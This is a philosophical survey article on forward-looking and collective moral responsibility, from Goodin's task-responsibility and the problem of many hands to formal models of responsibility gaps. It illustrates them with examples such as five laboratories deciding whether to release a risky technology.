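# Forward-looking moral responsibility of groups and systems, and its use in governing powerful technologies

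## What is forward-looking responsibility?

Forward-looking responsibility, which philosophers also call prospective responsibility, is responsibility for seeing to it that some state of affairs does or does not come about. They contrast it with backward-looking responsibility, which means being open to blame, praise or demands for repair because of something that has already happened. Everyday language uses the same words for both. "What is she responsible for?" can mean "What was her fault?" or "What is in her charge?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parent's responsibility for a child's care as an example of the second meaning.

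It is difficult to work out what someone is responsible for when nobody can ensure the outcome alone. Climate change is the standard example. In *Responsibility beyond Control* (2023), the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand add the risks of climate engineering, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. People may be unable to discover some of these risks until the harm occurs. Humanity may well be collectively responsible for such risks, but they argue that it would be odd to make each person answerable for the whole of climate change.

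The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2009), in *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare*, uses an example to distinguish what he calls blame-responsibility from task-responsibility. A reckless driver causes a collision. He and the innocent driver of the other car arrive at a small hospital with identical injuries, which will leave permanent damage unless someone treats them promptly. A police officer tells the doctor on duty who caused the crash. The reckless driver has blame-responsibility because he brought it about. The doctor had no part in the crash, but she has task-responsibility for treating the injuries because she is the only person there who can operate. Goodin allows that if there were only one operating theatre, the officer's information might break the tie over whom to treat first. But he thinks most people would want the doctor to treat the reckless driver first if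 his injuries were much worse.

### A duty to act and a responsibility for an outcome

Marion Smiley distinguishes responsibility from duty (*Collective Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised 2022). On her account, a duty is to perform a particular act, while a responsibility is to bring about a result, and the agent judges how to reach it. For example, a mechanic may have a duty to test the brakes of every bus on Monday. The director of the bus company is responsible for the passengers' safety, and that responsibility can't be reduced to a list of acts. *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases* (Olle Torpman, 2024) uses this distinction to answer the objection that forward-looking responsibility is a redundant concept because "she is responsible for the patients" only means "she has a duty to treat them".

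Goodin gave the idea a more exact form in 1995, in a passage that van de Poel and Sand adopt. To see to it that something happens, an agent must at a minimum:

- satisfy himself that some process is at work that will bring it about;
- check from time to time that the process is still working as expected;
- alter or replace it when it no longer seems likely to succeed.

The agent need not carry out the process personally. In Van de Poel and Sand's example, the director of a public transport company has to see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, instructs them to drive safely, and buys and maintains safe vehicles. They propose two conditions for assigning someone such a responsibility: the person must know at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome, and must be able to monitor that process and intervene so that it succeeds under normal circumstances.

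The phrase "under normal circumstances" means that a director who has done everything anyone could ask has met the responsibility even if a storm or a terrorist attack kills passengers. A director whose passengers arrive safely by luck, on unchecked brakes, has not met it. *The Food Warden*, a paper on synthetic biology, instead follows Goodin in treating a responsibility as prescribing an outcome, and counts failure to achieve that outcome as a possible breach of moral obligation. For risky activities, van de Poel and Sand's version seems better because it doesn't blame a careful director for the weather or excuse a careless one who was lucky. However, it makes compliance harder to judge from outside, because counting crashes isn't enough and someone has to look inside the company to tell whether the supervision was real.

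### Five senses of responsibility

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, examines situations in which people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its members. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book distinguishes five senses of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking, while obligation and virtue are forward-looking.

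Van de Poel and Sand use an example to distinguish three backward-looking senses of responsibility that are easily confused: accountability, blameworthiness and liability. Suppose you suddenly hit someone in the face during a conversation. A reasonable suspicion that you controlled your arm is enough to make you accountable, which means that she can fairly demand an explanation and you owe her one. If you explain that you have a condition that causes sudden seizures, you are not blameworthy, because blame requires control over what you did. You may still be liable, which means that you have to put things right, for instance by calling a doctor if she is hurt. Some philosophers accept liability only where there is blame, while others think that having caused the injury can be enough.

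Responsibility as obligation, the forward-looking kind already described, means that the agent ought to see to it that something is the case. Responsibility as virtue is a character trait. A person with this trait willingly takes on such obligations and weighs competing demands with judgement, which, according to the 2015 book, requires care, moral imagination and practical wisdom. An engineer shows the virtue when she notices a hazard outside her job description and takes on the task of dealing with it, whereas a colleague whose contract covers the hazard has the obligation whatever his character.

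Legal responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a paper on how people judge causes, applies this distinction from legal theory to an armed siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. It separates the responsibility the marksmen and their commanders may bear for the death from the responsibilities they had before the shooting, which included safeguarding bystanders, relatives and the police themselves. Legal and moral responsibility differ in their source. Legal responsibilities depend on statutes, contracts, courts and offices, while a moral responsibility can exist even if no authority has assigned it. A company may therefore comply with every regulation and still fail to meet its moral responsibilities.

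Van de Poel and Sand argue that an office does not automatically create a moral responsibility either. They discuss a politician or diplomat whose task is to solve the conflict in the Middle East. In their view, the appointment creates a political or legal task, but because the outcome is so far beyond the office-holder's control, the task becomes a moral responsibility only once he or she voluntarily accepts it.

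### Causing a harm and preventing the next one

Failure to meet a forward-looking responsibility can be grounds for blame later. Most theories require some wrongdoing before blame is appropriate, and *The Food Warden* cites van de Poel for the view that wrongdoing can be either breaking a duty or failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility. If a bus crashes because its brakes failed, investigators will want to know whether the director had made sure that someone inspected them. Van de Poel and Sand stress that whether someone *had* a forward-looking responsibility should be judged as if the event had not yet happened, by what the person could have known and influenced beforehand.

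The reverse inference, from having caused a harm to being the one who must prevent its recurrence, is less reliable. Residues of medicines people take end up in water, and European water operators have invoked the "polluter pays" principle to decide who should deal with them. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* argues that it is hard to identify the polluters without being arbitrary. Those who cause the pollution may also be unable to do anything about it, able to act only at excessive cost, or excusably ignorant of causing it. The paper therefore proposes also asking who is best placed to solve or reduce the problem.

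Some philosophers still derive a duty to remedy a harm directly from having caused it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lyons argues that because the United States helped cause poverty and racism in the past, it must now do everything it can to create opportunities for the poor and for minorities. Tracy Isaacs takes a middle position that seems easier to defend. She holds that agents who helped cause a harm and benefit from it bear a heavier burden, but that cause alone does not determine who must act.

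Goodin wants to go further and build public policy on task-responsibility. He would have governments ask who is best able to get people out of a problem instead of who caused it. He is arguing against the idea that the poor should bear the consequences of their own bad choices, and his best evidence is a reform that legislators made long ago for injured workers. Under the old law of negligence, a worker had to show that someone else was at fault, and many who needed help didn't get it. Legislators replaced that system with compulsory insurance, so a worker who falls off a ladder now receives compensation without anyone having to establish who was careless. Goodin argues that fault is, if anything, harder to trace in poverty than in a fall, and that officials who try make many mistakes. In Australia, for example, appeals overturned a third of the sanctions against welfare claimants for breaking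 their agreements.

Goodin had argued earlier that tasks of this kind often belong to a collective. In his chapter *Collective Responsibility* (in Schmidtz and Goodin 1998), he defends collective responsibility for welfare without supposing that "society" is a being with interests of its own. He holds that welfare ultimately belongs only to individuals. He gives the state responsibility for it because a coordinated body is often the only realistic means of securing it, or by far the most effective one.

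One could reply that blame deters, since the reckless driver may drive more carefully next time if the doctor leaves him in pain a little longer. Goodin points out that this is itself a forward-looking argument, and he would want strong evidence that the lesson works before inflicting the pain. Other objections are stronger. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to a similar principle in the 2015 book because the agent best placed to bring about one good may have something more valuable to do. Smiley accepts Goodin's pragmatism but denies that ability can simply replace cause. People have limited resources and moral energy, so assigning a task means ranking it against other tasks, and fairness bears on who should do it.

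The hospital case begins after the crash, which matters when applying it to prevention. A minute earlier, the driver was the person best able to prevent the crash. When the aim is to stop a harm before it happens, the agent creating the risk is often the one who can most easily reduce it, so Goodin's question will often lead to the same agent as a search for culprits. But it picks out that agent for their ability to reduce the risk, and it can also pick out others who share none of the fault.

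### Who can bear it

For most of its history, the debate about collective responsibility concerned past actions, and mainly whether a group can deserve blame at all. H. D. Lewis called the idea "barbarous" in 1948. Later critics were milder but argued that blame requires intentions, that intentions require a mind, and that groups don't have minds. Goodin's distinction between blame and task, which he traces to his book *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), offered a way to avoid the dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smiley attributes the wider shift in the debate to David Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which concerns what people owe for taking part in unjust structures, and a 2014 volume of *Midwest Studies in Philosophy* on forward-looking collective responsibility, edited by Peter French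 and Howard Wettstein. She also gives a reason from outside philosophy, the recognition that states, corporations and movements may now be the only agents able to prevent some kinds of suffering.

The turn to forward-looking responsibility reduced the metaphysical requirements for holding groups responsible. On Smiley's account, a group can bear this kind of responsibility without having a collective mind, but it must be a purposeful agent that can act in the world and take responsibility for making things happen. Some groups don't meet even these requirements, so it matters who is supposed to bear the responsibility.

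Van de Poel and Sand's example of a dangerous street illustrates the possibilities. A resident who worries about the traffic has no power to introduce speed bumps, traffic lights or a lower speed limit, all of which would help, so it would be unreasonable to say that the street's safety is her responsibility. The city council can introduce them. It is a collective agent, a group with a procedure for making decisions as a group, as are companies and states. The residents together could press the council or slow the traffic themselves, but they are an unorganised group because they have no shared way of making decisions.

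The 2015 book calls unorganised groups of a particular sort "occasional collections". According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article, these groups have no collective aim, but their members can reasonably be expected to organise or act jointly to avoid harm or do good. The book's case study is a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands, in which individual farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community all played different parts. Several of these participants are themselves collective agents, so an unorganised group may consist of highly organised bodies.

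Such a group cannot yet make collective decisions, including the decision to get organised, so someone has to begin. The resident could put up warning signs, bring her neighbours together or run for the council. Van de Poel and Sand think she may reasonably take responsibility for the street before she controls it, provided she has good grounds to believe that she can acquire the control she needs. This is usually more than morality requires of her, but they name three considerations that can make it obligatory: how serious and urgent the situation is, whether she has or could acquire capabilities that others lack, and how closely she is already connected with the problem.

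## Why are individual duties not enough?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands. In the modern state, so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult to say which of them is morally responsible for it. People usually blame the most senior official or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official had helped to cause the outcome and had acted willingly, and then to judge that official's excuses.

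Thompson describes a difficulty in identifying the responsible people, which suggests that such people exist. On the stricter definition in van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's 2015 book, only the group is responsible, so better record-keeping would not solve the problem. TU Delft's course page *The Problem of Many Hands* gives an example in which four people contribute to a fire brigade's new outfits, including the director who hired the designer and the man who cleans them. The promising new material causes cancer when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies. The four together caused his death, but it is hard to find one who did wrong.

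According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the 2015 book describes a version of the problem for each of its five senses of responsibility. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* draws a simpler contrast, taken from van de Poel and Zwart, between cases where something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, and cases where people need to act together to accomplish something. In its forward-looking form, the problem is that a group ought to secure an outcome that no member has a duty to secure. The usual reason is that no member is able to secure it, and nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. For example, no household can stabilise the climate, the case van de Poel and colleagues used in a 2012 article. The forward-looking form is in one way more serious, because a compensation fund can pay the cleaner's family without anyone finding a culprit, but it won't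 test the material beforehand.

### Five laboratories

Suppose that five laboratories have the same new technology, that all five intend to release it, and that serious harm follows if three or more do. If only one or two laboratories change their minds, at least three still release the technology and the harm occurs. Any three laboratories could prevent the harm by holding back together, but no laboratory can have a duty to prevent it alone, because none is able to.

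A single laboratory that doesn't know what the others will do may still affect the outcome. Its choice is decisive if exactly two of the other four release. If each of the others releases independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², because there are six ways to pick two laboratories out of four.

| Chance that each other laboratory releases | Chance that harm follows whatever this laboratory does | Chance that this laboratory's choice is decisive |
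|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 65.2% | 26.5% |
| 0.9 | 94.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.06% |

In this range, any one laboratory can do less about the harm as it becomes more likely. Real laboratories watch each other, though, so one that publicly holds back might persuade others to follow. These figures would then understate its influence.

### Acts that make no difference

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that none is defensible. His example is a Sunday drive, just for fun, in a car that uses a lot of fuel. The philosopher Ned Hettinger summarizes the argument in a teaching outline of the essay: the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will happen whether or not one person stays at home, and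 nobody can trace a storm or a flood to the drive. Sinnott-Armstrong compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

Sinnott-Armstrong recognises that an act can sometimes cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. If it takes three people to push an occupied car over a cliff and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in does cause harm. But he thinks this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, while the Sunday driver does neither. He also denies that an act is wrong merely because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, he sees nothing wrong with one more person talking loudly, since the others will keep talking loudly anyway.

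He still thinks individuals have some duties. If a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to repair it. A citizen has no duty to fill in one crack, even if everyone doing so would make the bridge safe, but she does have a duty to press the government to act.

The five laboratories are in nearly the same position as the people pushing the car, since three are enough to cause the harm and more than three take part. A laboratory that releases intends no harm, and if all five release, it is doing what is normal in its field. So none of them causes the harm by Sinnott-Armstrong's test, and each has a better excuse as more laboratories join in, which is a good reason to doubt the test. Hettinger objects that a person who pushes the car for exercise, knowing that someone is inside, is still responsible. He also points out that owning slaves was once usual. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that owning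 a slave is sufficient for harm by itself, so it doesn't matter whether it was unusual, but this answer doesn't cover the person who pushes for exercise.

Hettinger also worries that the argument proves too much. One citizen's letter or vote almost never changes a government's policy. If acts that make no difference cannot be obligatory, that seems to rule out a duty to press the government as well as a duty to stay at home.

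One way to defend both duties is to count an act's possible effects as well as its certain ones. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when the stakes are very large. Shelly Kagan developed the idea in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect the order, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the death of one chicken.

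This reply is powerful in the laboratories' case. If the harm would kill 10,000 people and each of the other laboratories releases with probability 0.9, one laboratory's release adds about 486 expected deaths. If that probability is 0.99, the release still adds about six. So when a laboratory decides, it usually doesn't know that its release will make no difference.

An act's expected effect equals its average share of the harm in the chicken case, but not in every case. A laboratory that thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or four of the others will release has a one in five chance of being decisive, which equals its share. If each of the others independently has a 0.9 chance of releasing, the laboratory's chance of being decisive is less than a quarter of that, and if it knows all four will release, it has no chance. John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime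 emissions seriously harm or kill one or two people is an average, so it doesn't settle the expected effect of one Sunday drive. Mark Budolfson, who rejects both Sinnott-Armstrong's view of climate ethics and Parfit's view of collective action, defends the principle that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile.

Suppose each of the five laboratories correctly believes that the other four will release. None expects its own restraint to achieve anything, so all five release and the harm follows, although none has breached a duty based on expected effects. The laboratories would also satisfy every such duty if two released and three held back, each of the three knowing that its restraint was decisive. That outcome would be far better, but duties based on expected effects don't tell the laboratories how to move to it from the first one, or which three should hold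 back.

The same result can arise when the laboratories are uncertain, if they lose something by holding back. Suppose a laboratory loses 1 unit by holding back and the world would lose 10 from the harm. At 0.9, restraint by one laboratory saves only about half a unit on average, so each is right to release if it considers only its own act. Three laboratories holding back together would lose 3 units and save 10.

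Parfit had another answer to the no-difference argument. He imagined a thousand torturers, none of whom makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, although together they leave their victims in agony. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set that together harms people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This is the principle Sinnott-Armstrong rejects with the airport example, though missing a flight is a small thing and the intuition weakens if the noise drowns out a fire alarm. Applied to the laboratories, Parfit's principle gives each of them a reason not to release. It still gives none of them the task of making sure that three hold back. (What people owe for taking part in harmful systems is a separate question.)

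### Responsibility gaps

Recent work in logic and computer science tries to state exactly when nobody is responsible. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 criticism made this principle famous. On Jiang and Naumov's demanding reading, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. A responsibility gap occurs when the bad outcome happens and no agent meets this condition.

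In one example, two factories share a river in which 15 kg of pollutant will kill the fish. If factory A has 20 kg, factory B has 10 kg and both dump, only A is responsible, because only A could have guaranteed that the fish survived. If each has 10 kg and both dump, both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same moment, neither could have guaranteed that the fish survived, so neither is responsible, whether one or both dump.

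Having the factories decide in turn narrows the gap. If A goes first and holds back, B knows that the fish now depend on it, so B is responsible if it dumps. But if A dumps, the fish die and nobody is responsible, since A had no guarantee that B would hold back. Jiang and Naumov say that A then has second-order responsibility, because by holding back it could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any deaths. They compare this to a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but otherwise the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov extend the idea to third and higher orders, and prove that when *n* agents each act once in a fixed order, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

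If the five laboratories decide simultaneously, any harm leaves a responsibility gap. If they decide in turn, the fifth to decide is responsible in the ordinary sense if it is the third to release. If all five release one after another, nobody is responsible at the first or second order, but each of the first three laboratories is responsible at the third order. Third-order responsibility is unlikely to persuade any laboratory to hold back, because the first can reply that its release would have been harmless if the others had stopped in time.

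The main alternative is to hold a group responsible, normally the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. When all five laboratories release simultaneously, any three of them form such a group, so there are ten possible groups and no way to choose between them. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a similar case, in which fishermen exhaust their fishing ground. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a degree of blameworthiness close to the maximum of 1, because together they could have guaranteed future fishing. The paper leaves the question of how to divide that blame among them for further research.

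The opposite of a gap is diffusion, in which two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome and each can blame the other. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give the example of a bill to fund AI research that the President vetoes and Congress fails to save by overriding the veto. Each could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure for two agents avoids diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, able to secure any decision alone. With more agents, it must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the participants' earlier choices lead to a point where one agent has that power. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) similarly proves that a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

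Both theorems allow safe decisions without a dictator. The diffusion theorem covers only procedures in which agents act in turn and know every earlier move, and Naumov and Tao say that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. The theorems also concern responsibility for every decision, good or bad, whereas someone trying to prevent harm cares only about the harmful ones. A procedure can close the gap for harmful decisions without a dictator, as an example from Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) shows. A woman and two men, each with a red, a white and a blue costume, enter a dance contest that disqualifies any team without a man and a woman in the same colour. If they choose costumes separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses first, each man can match her, so both men are responsible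 if the team is disqualified. Neither man is a dictator, because neither can get the team disqualified on his own. If the woman chooses last, she alone is responsible for a disqualification, but she is a dictator, because she can either match one of the men or wear a colour that neither has chosen.

### Using the gaps to design procedures

All these definitions concern responsibility for outcomes and apply only after the harm has happened. They don't establish that anyone had a duty to prevent it. But a designer can work out beforehand who will have a strategy that guarantees prevention, and when. Having such a strategy is close to having the ability to monitor and intervene that van de Poel and Sand require. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) extends the formal approach by treating forward-looking responsibility as a matter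 of degree.

Sometimes changing the order of decisions can't close a gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. Jiang and Naumov show that there is a gap whichever decides first, because neither can save an innocent prisoner alone. To close it, a state would have to change the powers of the board and the governor, for instance by letting the governor overrule a board that refuses clemency.

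Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study changes of this kind. In their example, three factories beside three lakes must each dump waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and any lake that receives two loads loses its fish. When the factories decide in turn, there is a responsibility gap. Putting the last two factories under one company closes the gap, because that company can always respond to what the first factory did, but putting the first two under one company does not.

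Mohsen and Naumov also want more than one agent to be responsible for every harmful outcome, to protect against an unreliable or rogue agent. They prove that if any division of control makes *k* agents responsible for every such outcome, then some division among only *k* agents does too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. Naumov and Tao treat this overlap in responsibility as a defect. Mohsen and Naumov's view seems better for preventing harm, although two responsible agents may each leave the work to the other.

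The five laboratories could use the same method if their releases came one at a time. Suppose one body had to approve the first release, another the second, and another the third. Each body could prevent the harm by refusing, so all three would be responsible if three releases went ahead. The third would bear the heaviest practical burden, since the first two could approve harmless releases in good conscience.

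Checking for responsibility gaps becomes difficult in large procedures. Five laboratories with two options each have 32 possible combinations of choices, and each additional laboratory doubles the number. Jiang and Naumov prove that testing for gaps is, in general, computationally hard when a compact formula describes the procedure. Thompson began with the excuses of individual officials and later also turned to the design of organisations, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017).

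### Gaps or poor definitions?

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that philosophers have been too quick to claim gaps in responsibility because they haven't analysed the cases properly. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was one of its causes, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger all cause the rescue, even if two could have managed it, because each belongs to a pair that would have been enough.

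Their third condition, the original one, requires that the person could have reduced her chances of being a *cause* of the outcome, whether or not she could have prevented it. If two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did, the first could not have saved the victim. But he could have avoided being one of the killers, so he is responsible. A definition that requires guaranteed prevention would hold neither sniper responsible, which can't be right as an account of blame.

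On this account, the gap among the laboratories disappears. When all five release, each belongs to a group of three whose releases were enough to cause the harm, and each could have chosen not to release. Whether all five are responsible then depends on whether it was reasonable to expect them to hold back. Braham and van Hees do not specify what counts as reasonable, but they give examples. They think it unreasonable to demand that a herder keep all his cattle off an overgrazed common if his family would starve, and they distinguish driving for pleasure from driving a woman in labour to hospital.

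Braham and van Hees rely on the same standard in discussing Philip Pettit's best-known example of a gap. Three workers decide whether to give up pay for a safety device by voting separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the pay cut goes through, although each worker rejects one of the three claims and so opposes the cut. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have voted no on every question. They hold all three responsible if it was reasonable to expect workers to vote against their honest opinions, and accept that Pettit is right if it was not. So better definitions remove some gaps, but in this case the disagreement shifts to what one can fairly ask of a voter.

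Braham and van Hees's definition is an improvement for assigning blame. It is less useful for prevention, and they say explicitly that they are not discussing prospective responsibility. A laboratory that holds back while the other four release avoids being a cause of the harm, but the harm still happens. There would be no harm if every laboratory held back, but their account does not make anyone responsible for ensuring that enough of them do.

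Braham and van Hees later found gaps in responsibility that their own definition leaves open. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they prove that no procedure without a dictator can both rule out gaps and ensure that everyone responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features. They also concede that their earlier reasons for thinking gaps unlikely are unconvincing outside committees. For example, two friends might agree to meet but forget to say whether at the station or the café. If they guess differently, and neither had an option that was less likely to fail, nobody is responsible for the missed meeting. Braham and van Hees do not think all such failures are trivial, and cite the economist Samuel Bowles's account of sharecroppers in India, for whom a failure to coordinate is one source of poverty.

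Three laboratories are in much the same position as the friends if each is willing to hold back provided it knows the other two will. When they have to choose, each can only guess what the others will do, but any of them could have called the others beforehand.

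## Which groups can have a duty?

Suppose one of the three willing laboratories calls the other two. Before the call, each laboratory had duties of its own. Whether the three together also had a duty to hold back, or acquired one during the call, depends on what a group needs to have duties. Philosophers disagree least about groups that already have a way of making decisions, such as companies, councils and states.

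### Groups with a decision procedure

Peter French, and later Christian List and Philip Pettit, argued that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. French argued this because he thought a group's identity is more than the sum of its members' identities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports his argument that some descriptions are true only of groups. For example, no individual can disband or pass an amendment.

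List and Pettit concentrate on how such a group works. As Giubilini and Levy (2018) summarise this view in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, the group has something like beliefs and desires, and a capacity to act on them that doesn't depend on what each member believes or wants. The group's rules for making decisions supply all of these. A company may release polluting waste, for instance, because it aims to make a profit and has concluded that releasing the waste is the most effective way to do so. Pettit's three workers, who voted themselves a pay cut that each of them opposed, show how far a group's conclusion can depart from its members' views.

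The political philosopher Stephanie Collins uses the word "collective" for a group with a decision procedure that can respond to moral considerations (Collins (2019), in *Group Duties*). The procedure takes in beliefs and preferences and turns them into decisions. She sets three conditions for belonging to such a group:

- the member is committed, at least tacitly, to abiding by the procedure;
- the member has some input into it;
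- the member can act as the group when carrying out its results.

The procedure must also be distinct from how any one member makes personal decisions. These conditions are easy to meet. A state meets them, and so do a few friends who talk until they agree on a weekend outing. Even a dictatorship can qualify if the dictator decides as leader and not for personal gain, and if the followers are committed to the arrangement and could leave. Gendreau (2020), in a review of *Group Duties*, asks how much the followers have to know. If a well-meaning leader secretly decides by rolling dice, and a follower would leave if they found out, it is doubtful that membership gives that follower any duties.

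When a group of this kind has a duty, its members must use their positions to get the group to fulfil it. For example, if a laboratory ought to hold back a release, an engineer there might argue for this to the committee that decides. The philosopher Bill Wringe objects that members could shed such duties simply by ceasing to be committed to the procedure. Collins accepts in her response to critics, also titled *Group Duties*, that the duties of membership would lapse, but says that a person who leaves may still have ordinary individual duties to rejoin the group or to press it from outside.

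Blaming a group seems to require that it have more than a decision procedure. In Giubilini and Levy's sense, to blame a company is to treat it as a fitting target of resentment or indignation. Matthew Baddorf argues that groups can't be accountable because they aren't conscious. But a bus company can check its brakes without feeling anything. It has to be able to find out that brakes matter, decide on inspections and carry them out. This supports Smiley's view that a group can bear forward-looking responsibility without a collective mind.

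The difference between duties and blame may be smaller than it looks, though. Collins argues that something can have duties only if it can fulfil at least one of them for the right reasons, and so earn moral praise. *Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson 2014) uses a notion of obligation on which anyone who fails to meet one is to blame for the failure. If either is right, a group that could never deserve praise or blame could have no duties.

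### The individualist objection

Individualists doubt that groups act or have minds. Max Weber argued in 1914 that nobody can tell a truly collective action from the identical actions of many people, and R. S. Downie added in 1969 that groups make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous, partly because he thought it unjust to blame people for what others in their group did. He reasoned that people are guilty only for conduct they themselves considered wrong.

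Jan Narveson's *Collective Responsibility* (2002) concedes that belonging to a group influences what people do, but holds that any moral claim about a group must translate into requirements on particular people. Narveson argues that if a crime belonged only to the group and to no particular member, there would be no just way to distribute blame or punishment among the members.

Defenders of group responsibility usually start from how people already treat groups. David Cooper pointed out in 1968 that people blame clubs and nations as well as individuals. He conceded that this blame might be mistaken, so he added an argument about membership. A club can remain the same club when its members change, so a statement about the club doesn't entail a statement about any particular person. Deborah Tollefsen argues that anger at a group isn't just misdirected anger at its members.

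Lewis's complaint has little force against forward-looking duties. If a bus company has a duty to recall its unsafe buses, nobody has to take the blame for what a colleague did. Narveson's demand is more reasonable, because a duty that never required anything of any person would be useless, but an organised group can meet it. At any given time, the company's procedures determine who must order the recall and who must bring the buses in. The company still has the duty after those people resign, so no fixed list of individual duties could replace it.

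Giubilini and Levy raise a different objection. They grant that groups can be morally responsible, but argue that this responsibility is genuinely collective only if the group meets two requirements. First, its identity, intentions and actions must be more than the sum of its members'. Second, they must still be the product of its members' identities, intentions and actions. Companies fail the second requirement, they argue, because a chief executive could release waste into a river on the company's behalf by signing a form, so the company acts like one large individual. They think that only people engaged in a joint action, such as dragging someone's car into a lake, meet both requirements.

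For organised groups, this dispute is mostly about classification, because a company that is "one large individual" can have duties just as a person can. Giubilini and Levy discuss only responsibility for the past. Their argument matters more for people who have no shared way of making decisions and have not yet acted together.

### A trapped man and three passers-by

Most of the debate about unorganised groups goes back to Virginia Held's 1970 paper on "random collections", sets of people who share some characteristic but have no method of their own for deciding together. In one of her examples, three pedestrians find a man trapped under a collapsed building. They could free him by moving the beams together, but they can't agree which beam to move first, and he dies. Held argued that any reasonable person could see that they had to coordinate, so the collection is responsible for "failing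 to turn itself into an organized group". She thought this responsibility falls on every member, though perhaps in very different proportions.

Giubilini and Levy reply that if every member is responsible, calling the collection responsible adds nothing. They also use Stanley Bates's argument that a pedestrian who tried to organise the others did not take part in the inaction, so the collection that failed contains only people who are individually at fault. This may be right about blame, but it works less well for duties. Before anyone has acted, nobody knows which pedestrians will try, and all three belong to the group that could free the man.

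Schmid also defends Held's conclusion that a random collection of people can be open to blame, but puts less weight on organisation. On this view, blame depends on whether the strangers have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together.

Gunnar Björnsson's *Being implicated* (2021) has a version of the case that clarifies how individual and group duties are related. A house collapses in an earthquake and a beam pins a man. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear his fading cries, but the site looks dirty, the weather is unpleasant, and none of them stops. Any two could have moved the beam and taken him to hospital. One alone could not have moved it or found help. Björnsson uses the case to ask when guilt and indignation are fitting. To ask what duties the passers-by have beforehand, suppose instead that they can see and hear one another.

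Björnsson has worked through the possibilities with another rescue, in which any two of three adults on a beach could launch a lifeboat and save fifteen children who are drifting out to sea (Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*). His reasoning applies to the trapped man as follows:

- If all three passers-by are willing, none of them in particular has to help, because the other two would free him anyway.
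- If only one is willing, she can't help to free him, because nobody will join her. Each of the others could free him by joining her, so each of them ought to.
- If none is willing, none of them can help to free him, because one who changed her mind would be alone at the beam.

These individual duties depend on the attitudes of the other people present. But in every version the three could free the man together, and it seems that they ought to. It is hard to explain this by giving each of them a conditional duty to help if her help would make a difference. Someone who came across the man alone would have the same conditional duty, yet she has no duty to free him. And if all three refuse, none of them breaks the conditional duty, even though the man dies because of their indifference.

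The agency objection is that the three passers-by, as a group, are not an agent and so have no duty to free the man. An agent with a duty normally has some control over its goals, some grasp of moral considerations, and beliefs that guide what it does. Each passer-by has all of these, but the group does not. The objection assumes that only an agent able to act on a duty can have one.

### Duties to organise

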